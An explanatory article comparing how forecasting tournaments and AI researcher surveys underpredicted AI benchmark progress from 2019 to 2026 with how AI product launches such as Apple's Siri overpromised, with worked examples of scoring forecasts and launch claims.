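# Why forecasters underpredicted AI benchmark progress while AI products often overpromised

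## The two records and how each is scored

For several years, researchers have asked experts, skilled amateurs and members of the public to forecast how well AI systems will do on tests of mathematics, programming and other skills. Most of the forecasts were too low when checked against the results. Over the same years, many of the AI products that technology companies announced and advertised did less than the companies had said, or reached customers late.

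Forecasters underpredicted AI's progress in mathematics. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast, among other things, when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and subject experts had given it 8.6%.

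The product case is Apple's voice assistant, Siri. In June 2024 Apple (2024) announced a version that would draw on a user's own messages and mail and act on whatever was on the screen, with some features to follow "over the course of the next year". Apple (2026) began releasing the rebuilt assistant, called Siri AI, on 14 September 2026, twenty-seven months after the announcement. By then the company had agreed to pay $250 million to settle a class action over its advertising, without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities* (2026).

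A probability of 2.3% and a delay of more than two years are different kinds of error, so comparing them requires defining some terms.

### Benchmarks, forecasts and outcomes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 programming problems that software projects had logged on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a system's score is the percentage it solves. FrontierMath consists of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. RE-Bench, made by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sets seven open-ended machine learning problems. Its scale puts the supplied starting code at 0 and the performance of human experts at 1, so a system that outperforms the experts scores above 1. METR also reports a time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes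 at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

Benchmarks saturate when scores come so near the ceiling that they no longer distinguish good systems from better ones. The ceiling can be below 100% because some tasks contain mistakes. Analysts estimate that 5 to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, according to a review of a 2025 forecasting survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

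A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes instead of naming one. Its median is the value that the forecaster thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. A 90% interval is the range that leaves a 5% chance below it and a 5% chance above. A group's median forecast is the middle value when its members' answers are put in order. Metaculus, a forecasting website, publishes a version of the group median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual, so scoring a group by its median scores it near its best.

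Superforecasters earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions, which doesn't imply special knowledge of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes them as people with a record of accuracy "over short time horizons". Their forecasts, like anyone else's, are commonly compared with trend extrapolation, which assumes that the past rate of change will continue. On the 38 questions the institute has scored so far, which cover climate and weapons as well as AI, individual forecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

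Resolution is the settling of a forecasting question by the observed outcome. The person who writes the question sets the rules beforehand, but problems can still arise. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for the best RE-Bench score at the end of 2025 was 1.1, close to the recorded outcome of 1.13. But the 1.13 came from one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thought that rival models might have scored higher if tested. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, the median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI first gave the outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the miss from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points. Another question, on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people's opinions, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped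 the category.

The best score on record is the highest that anyone has measured and published, so the true frontier can be higher but is hardly ever lower. Missing tests therefore make forecasters who predicted too little progress look more accurate than they were.

The Forecasting Research Institute calls superforecasters "more pessimistic" than experts about AI, meaning only that they gave lower odds to high scores. Pessimism about AI progress here means expecting little of it, not fearing it. Someone can expect fast progress and still fear its consequences. Of the 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, half expected machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a one-in-ten chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Plainer terms are "too slow", for a forecast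 of less progress than occurred by the stated date, and "too fast", for a forecast of more.

### Scores, dates and claims

People make three kinds of statement about AI that are easy to confuse. One is a forecast of the score AI will reach on a test by a given date. In 2025, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on one of the Forecasting Research Institute's panels, estimated that the best system would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best system had reached 94% by September 2026, as he reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

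Another kind of forecast gives an expected date for an event. Todd cites a survey from December 2024 in which more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar award. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, Todd writes, although formal validation could take several years. A probability that something will happen by a certain year is also a forecast of this kind, because it gives one point on a distribution over dates. Superforecasters who gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance had put nearly all their probability on later years or on never.

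The remaining kind is a present-tense claim about what a product does. Apple's June 2024 announcement contains both such a claim and a promise. Apple wrote in a picture caption that Siri "can now take hundreds of new actions in and across apps", and in the main text that Siri "will be able to" do so. No customer had the software that day, so the caption, read literally, was false. The main text was a promise, which one can score only after its deadline. Apple's deadline, "over the course of the next year", was June 2025 on the strict reading and the end of 2025 on the most generous one, and Apple missed both. Companies also keep some dated promises. When Apple (2026) announced Siri AI in June 2026, it said that users would get a test version "later this year", and the release began in September.

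A launch claim is a company's public statement of what a product does, or will do by a given date. Scoring it means comparing it with delivered capability, which is what the released product does for ordinary users or in independent tests. A launch claim that includes a date is a forecast of that date and can be scored like any other forecast.

The direction of an error depends on the kind of statement, and with dates it flips, because an early event means that progress was fast:

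| Statement | What to compare | Too little expected or promised | Too much expected or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score by a date | Best score on that date with the median forecast | The score is higher | The score is lower |
| A date for an event | Actual date with the median or promised date | The event comes earlier | The event comes later |
| A present-tense claim about a product | Delivered capability with the claim | The product does more | The product does less |

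The same forecasters can underestimate progress on one benchmark and overestimate it on another in the same year. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey expected a score of 62% on Cybench, a benchmark of tasks from professional hacking competitions, but the outcome was 82%, 20 points higher. They expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the outcome was 80.9%, about 7 points lower.

Speakers also differ in what they could have known. A company that writes "can now" needs no foresight, since it can try the product before it publishes. A company that promises a date does need foresight, though it has some control over the result. A forecaster outside the company has no control but can state odds, so a single miss counts less against them. An event with a true probability of 2.3% happens about once in 43 tries, so the Olympiad result alone cannot show that anyone forecast badly. A run of such surprises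 can, provided that the questions do not all depend on the same burst of progress.

### An invented forecast and an invented claim

Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 40% for the best score on some benchmark next December, with a 90% interval from 30% to 55%. If the best score turns out to be 70%, the outcome minus the median is +30 points. The positive sign means that progress was faster than forecast.

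The interval helps us estimate the outcome percentile, which is the point in the forecaster's own distribution where the outcome fell. A percentile near 100 means the forecast was too low. Here the 95th percentile is 55%, so an outcome of 70% falls above it, and how far above depends on the shape of the upper tail. If the tail follows a normal distribution, the 15 points between the median of 40% and 55% equal 1.64 standard deviations. One standard deviation is then about 9 points, and 70% is 3.3 standard deviations above the median. That is roughly the 99.95th percentile, so the forecaster in effect gave a result this high about a 1 in 2,000 chance.

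Now take a second forecaster with the same median of 40% and an interval from 10 to 80%. The error in the median is again 30 points. By the same arithmetic a standard deviation is now about 24 points and the outcome falls near the 89th percentile, a mild surprise. Both were too slow, but only the narrow forecast was badly wrong about its own reliability. (For a forecast of dates one counts from the far end, so that a figure near 100 keeps its meaning. With 97.7% of their probability on later years, the superforecasters' percentile for the Olympiad was about 98.)

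Percentage points also measure progress crudely. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped path, rising slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Analysts therefore often convert a score p to its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), which makes such a path roughly a straight line. A forecaster who predicted 5% when the score reached 15% missed by 10 percentage points, and one who predicted 40% when it reached 70% missed by 30. On the log-odds scale the two misses are almost equal, at 1.21 and 1.25 units.

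As an example of a claim, suppose a company advertises an office assistant that "completes your expense reports without help". Independent testers give it 100 reports, and it finishes 30 unaided. The advertisement contains no number, so the scorer has to supply one. A buyer would probably take the words to mean that the assistant nearly always succeeds, which the scorer might put at 95%. The score is delivered capability minus the claim, so 30% minus 95% gives an overpromise of 65 percentage points. Luck in the choice of reports doesn't explain the gap, since 30 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 22 to 40%.

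The wording of the company's claim might change the score. If the company had written "can complete expense reports", a lawyer could argue that the claim was true because the product completed thirty of them, and there would be no error to score. Evidence on products often has this weakness, because the size of an overpromise depends on how one reads an advertisement, whereas the forecaster wrote down the 40% and the interval in advance. The testers' choices also matter, since they might have picked harder reports than most offices produce, just as the company presumably picked easy ones for its demonstration.

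In the same example, a forecaster had predicted a year before the launch that the best assistant would finish 10% of these reports. The result was 30%, so the forecast was 20 points too low and the company's promise was 65 points too high. Both errors can occur for the same product on the same test.

### What could produce opposite errors

The two records may err in opposite directions because they come from different people, reflect different incentives, or concern different quantities. Tournament forecasters and survey respondents are mostly outside the companies whose products they are judging, and people who build AI may expect more of it than people who watch. If so, the gap should show when both groups answer the same question. Incentives might also explain the gap, because a forecaster gains from being accurate and a company gains from being believed. The same engineer might give one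 figure in a private forecast and another on stage. Or the quantities might differ, with forecasters judged mostly on benchmark scores and companies on whether a product works for its customers. In that case, one honest person could underestimate how fast scores will rise and overestimate how soon products will work.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, says that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thought the 2025 survey largely supported this, with revenue as an exception. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Revenue is at least a rough sign that customers find a product useful, and forecasters underpredicted it as well as benchmark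 progress.

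## Forecasting tournaments on benchmark scores, 2019 to 2025

Forecasting tournaments provide the most exact record of what people expected from AI. Entrants submit numerical forecasts, usually full probability distributions, before anyone knows the result, and the organisers score them afterwards. Three large tournaments between 2019 and 2022 included questions about AI benchmarks, some with deadlines as late as 2030. Entrants in all three underestimated benchmark progress. But entrants in one tournament were too optimistic about computer hardware and the number of AI research papers, and entrants in another were too optimistic about green technology.

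### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021, the research group of Berkeley machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best published score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, were tests for language models. MATH consists of problems from American high-school mathematics contests, without multiple-choice options. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on them, according to a 2023 article on the blog Planned Obsolescence. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams in 57 subjects, and random guessing earns about 25%. The other two benchmarks were for computer vision. Something Something v2 measures how well a system recognises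 what happens in a video, and adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how often a system correctly classifies pictures altered to fool it.

Each benchmark carried a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years. With 60 to 70 entrants, that came to about $80 a head per benchmark, or $20 for each forecast. The first results came in after ten months:

| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast for June 2022 | Best score | Outcome minus forecast |
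|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

When the forecasters made their predictions, the best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9%. They expected it to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached about 50%. In log-odds, it rose by 2.61 instead of the expected 0.67, almost four times as much. They had forecast 52% for June 2025, so progress was about three years ahead of their forecast.

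The results for MATH and MMLU were both above the crowd's 95th percentile. According to Planned Obsolescence, the crowd had thought even a score above 20% on MATH was extremely unlikely. Forecasters with accurate 90% ranges would still miss on at least two of four independent questions about one time in twenty, so the number of misses is only moderate evidence that this crowd's ranges were inaccurate. The size of the MATH miss is much stronger evidence.

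Some of the error might have been due to unlucky timing. Google published the 50.3% result, from a system called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. But a day's delay would only have moved the error to the following year, for which the crowd had forecast 21%.

Hypermind's software also contributed to the errors by capping how wide a distribution entrants could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that, without the cap, his MMLU range would have contained the result. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have landed above his 95th percentile. In *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), Lifland reports finishing 70th of 146 in the contest's first year, slightly above average despite missing badly on both benchmarks.

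Low pay doesn't explain the miss either. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. They worked at a high hourly rate and could enter any distribution. The score AI reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

Specialists probably expected even less than the crowd did. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that the crowd's forecasts for MATH were higher than he would have guessed, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. When his group released the dataset, at least one person said it was pointless because it was far too hard for models at the time. But no other machine learning researchers seem to have recorded numerical forecasts beforehand, so their accuracy can't be measured.

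In July 2022, after an hour's discussion with his research group, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. He published his reasoning in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). The best MATH score had been rising by about 2.9 percentage points a month, which would have taken it to 85% by June 2023. But scores on other benchmarks had tended to jump early and then slow down, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace and forecast 71%.

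He also listed ways to improve on Minerva and estimated the gain from each. Minerva answered each problem many times and submitted its most common answer. The right answer was among its attempts far more often than it was the most common one, so a better method of choosing might add 8 to 25 points. Together, the improvements suggested a median of 71% again. He allowed a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress, then raised his median to 73% because forecasters on Metaculus were at 74%. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), a copy of the Hypermind question, drew 60 forecasters.

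The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution. On MMLU, his median forecast was 82% and the result was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did.

Hypermind's entrants still underpredicted progress. In July 2022, their median forecasts for June 2023 were 64.1% on MATH and 72.5% on MMLU, about 6 and 14 points too low. The MMLU forecast looked low even at the time. Chinchilla, a model from Google's sister company DeepMind, had the best overall score, 67.5%, but Minerva did much better on the science and mathematics questions that make up a third of the test. Steinhardt calculated that a system matching the stronger model on each type of question would have scored 74.2%, which was higher than the crowd's median for a year ahead.

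Steinhardt's success is based on two questions, and he also judged any doubtful cases on MATH, an arrangement he called "a bit sketchy". Still, his success shows that in 2022 there was enough public information to make a reasonable forecast for the following year.

### The Metaculus tournament

Benchmark scores were one of four groups of questions in a Metaculus contest that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned in 2019. The other groups covered computing hardware (such as the performance of the best graphics chips per dollar), counts of new AI papers on a public preprint server, and economic indicators (such as the weight of technology companies in the stock market). The contest had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and offered prize money.

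By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, used them to check whether the crowd tended to overpredict or underpredict progress. For each question, he found the percentile at which the outcome fell in the crowd's final distribution, reversing the scale for questions where a lower number meant more progress. If the crowd has no bias and judges its own uncertainty well, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, with about a tenth of outcomes below the 10th percentile and half below the 50th.

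Prieto used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the observed percentiles with an even spread. The test statistic is the largest gap, across all percentiles from 0 to 100, between the share of outcomes that fell below a percentile and the share an even spread would put there. With 69 independent questions, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 16 percentage points only one time in twenty. The gap in Prieto's data was too small to reject an even spread, so he found no evidence of an overall bias.

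Prieto found, however, that opposite errors had cancelled out in the pooled test. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated it on hardware and paper counts. It also slightly overestimated progress on economic indicators, by an amount that chance could explain. The difference between benchmarks and the other categories was statistically strong. The 95% confidence interval for the average outcome percentile on benchmarks didn't overlap with the intervals for hardware or papers, and overlapped with the interval for economic indicators by only 2 percentage points. A regression comparing the groups supported the same conclusion. However, these calculations treat each question as independent evidence, even though questions about the same quantity at different dates are related.

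Forecasts that overestimated progress often missed by a lot. In those cases, the outcome was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

Prieto gave reasons to doubt his own suggestion that AI advanced quickly on well-defined tests while the attention and resources it attracted lagged behind. Some of the hardware questions concerned the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Most of those machines, as far as he could tell, run scientific simulations and do little AI work, and some of the fastest did not even contain the graphics chips that AI depends on. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. In at least one round, Lifland, who came 15th in this tournament, extended the trend in paper counts without allowing for the season. He thought the contest mostly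 tested skill at drawing a distribution around a trend. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they give little evidence about the period that followed.

The doubts apply to the measures on which the crowd overpredicted progress, so they don't weaken the finding that it underpredicted progress on benchmarks.

The crowd's accuracy was mediocre. Prieto used a log score, which rewards a forecast according to how much probability it placed near the true value. A forecast that spread its probability evenly over the permitted range scored zero. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. Accuracy did not fall when more time passed between a question's close and its resolution. It did not rise with the number of forecasters either,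 perhaps because every question had at least 25.

The prize money evidently didn't guarantee good forecasts. In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus ran an earlier series on AI for a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. Their average score on numerical questions was 1.77, but only 11 such questions had resolved, so the comparison is rough. Metaculus reports that the AI forecasts on its site, taken together, clearly beat naive baselines. That is compatible with Prieto's figures, since forecasters can beat a naive baseline on AI and still predict it less well than other subjects.

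### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its 2022 tournament, the source of the 2.3% figure for the Olympiad gold medal, to learn why experts and skilled generalists disagree about dangers to humanity and whether each side could persuade the other. From June to October, entrants worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though some accounts reverse the two figures. According to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

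The tournament had 172 questions, and 38 had resolved by mid-2025. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks or contests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
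| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress on all four benchmarks, and superforecasters were further off each time. How much this should have surprised them depends on how strongly the four outcomes were correlated. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities multiply to about 1 in 32,000. If a single cause, such as a general advance in language models, produced all four, the joint probability could be as high as their lowest single probability, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the experts, the same two limits are about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. The outcomes were probably strongly correlated, because models from the same few companies set the records on all four tests. The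 four surprises therefore amount to perhaps one or two separate pieces of evidence.

The superforecasters underpredicted progress partly because they did not follow the field closely. In the opening round, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50.3% at the end of June. They raised their forecasts by the end of the tournament, but the experts had accounted for Minerva's result from the start.

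Even forecasters who revised their predictions because of the MATH result underestimated how soon AI would succeed at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lifland moved his median date for an AI gold medal from 2047 to 2033, but AI reached gold level in 2025. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several systems earned the maximum of 42 points in 2026.

The QuALITY result has a counterexample in Lifland's Metaculus question, *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022), which covered the more difficult part of the same dataset. The crowd of 36 forecast 80.6, but the best score by January 2025 was 69.7, about 11 points lower. A different crowd and a different scoring method were enough to reverse the direction of the error.

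The tournament's forecasts about computing also point in the opposite direction from those on Metaculus. Entrants estimated the cost of the most expensive AI training runs and how fast it would grow. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, superforecasters expected growth of 6 to 11% a year and experts 6 to 20%, while Epoch AI's estimate was 34 to 91%. Starting from $60 million, Epoch AI's figure for the time, eight years of growth at 10% would raise the cost of a training run to about $130 million. Growth at 34% would raise it to about $620 million, and at 91% to nearly $11 billion.

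Planned Obsolescence reported that experts and superforecasters both expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million, whereas the blog's own forecast was more than $1 billion by 2025. The experts had started much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their estimates during the discussions. Forecasters in one tournament overestimated how fast supercomputers would improve, while forecasters in another seem to have greatly underestimated the growth of training budgets. These are quite different things, although analysts label both "compute".

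The entrants underpredicted progress in AI but overpredicted it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts, 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

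The institute does not explain why forecasters overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture. A likely reason is that both depend on building industrial plants, which requires finance, permits, cheap electricity and customers, so forecasters who relied on developers' plans would have expected too much. An AI benchmark record requires only one laboratory to publish one good result. This difference would also explain why experts, who knew the most about planned projects, were less accurate than superforecasters on the two climate questions but more accurate on AI. This is a conjecture, and two questions are too few to confirm it.

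The errors roughly balanced across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median entrant.

### Comparison with simple algorithms

Individual entrants did no better than trend extrapolation or an even simpler algorithm that forecast no change. There was weak evidence that the median of all their forecasts beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

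The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the algorithms' success partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, or slow-moving quantities that kept to their trends. A "no change" forecast is nearly perfect on such questions. A forecaster who allows for some chance of a surprise loses a little accuracy each time it doesn't happen.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with Samotsvety, had described the problem two years earlier in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023). Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year. Someone who forecasts 2% every year is exactly right, but will look worse than someone who forecasts roughly zero until the catastrophe happens, which takes 50 years on average.

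Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's score each year is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A forecaster who accurately gives a catastrophe a 2% chance each year loses 0.02 in each year without one, while a forecaster who says 0.1% loses 0.001. After 49 such years they have lost about 1.0 and 0.05, so the less accurate forecaster is well ahead. If the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, the accurate forecaster loses another 3.9 and the other loses 6.9, which brings the totals to 4.9 and 7.0 and puts the accurate forecaster ahead. A tournament that scores questions after two or three years will usually end before the catastrophe happens.

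AI benchmark scores stayed flat only briefly. A "no change" forecast for MATH in August 2021 would have been 6.9%, even further from the result of 50.3% than the Hypermind crowd's 12.7%. Forecasters could hardly extrapolate a trend, because the dataset was only months old and had almost none. The paper that introduced MATH had even reported, according to Planned Obsolescence, that making models larger raised scores very slowly. A year later, extending the trend without adjustment gave 85% for 2023, about 15 points too high, while "no change" gave 50%, about 19 points too low. Steinhardt's 73% was closer than both because he assumed that progress would slow. The algorithms' good results in the 2022 tournament are therefore weak evidence of how well they would do on AI questions alone, since the tournament had few of them.

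Forecasters also put little work into each question. Sempere blames scoring systems that reward forecasting on many questions, and platforms that pay little or nothing, so that forecasting remains a hobby and skilled people leave as their careers advance. He also points out that groups of good short-term forecasters can disagree widely. Samotsvety expected larger changes from AI than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did. The superforecasters' results therefore depend partly on which of them the organisers happened to recruit.

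## Surveys asking AI researchers when milestones will be reached

Few AI researchers enter forecasting tournaments or publish numerical predictions. According to Planned Obsolescence, the best systematic evidence of what they expected comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Respondents to its Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate when AI will be able to do particular things. The survey has had four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and the results of the last came out in 2026.

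### From answers to dates

In 2016 and 2022, Grace's team sent its survey to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, and invited about 20,000 people. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the 2024 round.

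Each respondent answers a random selection of the questions. In 2023 each respondent considered four of 39 tasks, which ranged from folding laundry to replicating a machine learning paper, so each task drew about 250 estimates. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to. Half the respondents give the years by which they think a task has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the probability that the task will be feasible within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

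Either way, a respondent supplies three points on a curve of probability against time. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fill in the rest with a gamma distribution, a family of curves that covers only positive times and has two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. For each respondent they choose the curve with the smallest squared distance from the three points. They then average the curves of all n respondents, year by year:

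F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The surveys report the year in which the researchers' average probability for a milestone reaches 50%. Suppose one researcher gives a milestone a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives it 10%. The average is 50%, so the reported date is 2040, although neither researcher gave it a 50% chance by then.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers. The original analysis had fitted a two-parameter curve to each respondent's three answers. Such a curve can't always match all three, and it turned one respondent's 90% chance within 150 years into 99.98%. These distortions hardly affect the group's result, but the method of combining respondents does. Grace's team had asked about human-level AI in two ways, once about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and once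 about every occupation. Adamczewski pooled the two versions and used the median respondent's probability instead of the mean. This gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2073, compared with the published date of 2047 for tasks.

The two versions should have produced similar dates, since an occupation consists of tasks, but the gap was about 70 years or more in every round:

| Round | Response rate | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
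|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation", or may estimate when employers will adopt the machines, although they are asked to ignore adoption. They also consider several specific jobs before the question about all occupations, which might make full automation seem more distant.

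Researchers' forecasts depend on the form of the question. In 2023, researchers asked how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for the probability at set dates gave a median of 30% for 20 years ahead, and reached 50% only at 40 years. Because changing the form of the question can double the forecast wait, the answers don't reflect settled opinions. Comparisons between survey rounds with the same wording are more reliable than any single date.

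### How the 2016 forecasts fared

In 2023, the writer Scott Alexander checked the 2016 forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly*, comparing the researchers' median date for each of 32 milestones with the year AI reached it, if it had. Six milestones came earlier than expected and six later. The researchers had predicted that AI would be able to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right. The only outcome outside their 90% intervals was AI's failure to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

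Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published a second check in February 2023 using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The surveyed researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each to take two-thirds as long. Rethink Priorities counted ten milestones that AI had reached, and the researchers had expected about nine.

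The researchers therefore had the overall pace about right, but the score is weaker evidence that they could predict individual milestones. Giving all 32 milestones a 30% chance would have scored about 0.215, practically the same. Rounding in the check probably worsened the researchers' score by 5 to 10%, so the comparison is slightly unfair to them. They also had some idea of the order, since shuffling their forecasts at random among the milestones worsened the score to 0.31.

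Errors in opposite directions also cancelled out, as in the Metaculus tournament. AI progressed faster than the researchers had expected in language and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

### The 2022 forecasts and the arrival of ChatGPT

In the summer of 2022, Grace's team asked about the same 32 milestones in the same words. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of them by 2023, all before the researchers' median dates. Any milestone reached by 2023 had to be early, because the earliest median date was 2024. But the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached that early. If their forecasts had been accurate, at most about three of the 32 milestones should have been reached so soon.

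AI had reached some of the nine before the survey began. The program Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach that level of play in 2027. To check whether old achievements on the list had confused people, Alexander looked at five milestones that no system had met until ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the survey closed. The researchers had expected these to take five, four, five, ten and nine years. Across the list, the order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

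Alexander suspects that respondents judge how hard a task sounds and then pick a number of years to match, which would lead them to give roughly the same number whenever they are asked. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, half the shift expected if respondents had given the same number of years both times. The 2016 answers also look like round guesses. For 15 of the 32 milestones, the median was exactly ten years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that survey, reports median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of automating all labour. The 2016 guesses scored well because AI happened to achieve many medium-sounding tasks within about six years, but the same guesses in 2022 put milestones far too late.

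Planned Obsolescence also collected statements from prominent researchers who said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had surprised them. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had once expected anything resembling a human mind to take hundreds of years. Statements made afterwards are weaker evidence than dated forecasts because people who weren't surprised have less reason to speak up, but these agree with the survey and with the tournament results on MATH.

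### The shift in 2023

Grace's team ran the next round in the autumn of 2023, about fourteen months after the previous one. Companies had released ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several rivals in the meantime. The date by which respondents gave machines even odds of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. The equivalent date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Inviting a wider pool of researchers doesn't seem to have caused the change.

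Forecasts for individual tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks that also appeared in the 2022 survey, 21 forecasts moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. It is odd that researchers moved their forecast for the final goal 13 years earlier but barely changed their dates for the steps towards it. Perhaps forecasts of distant dates are mostly impressions, which a year of dramatic news can easily shift.

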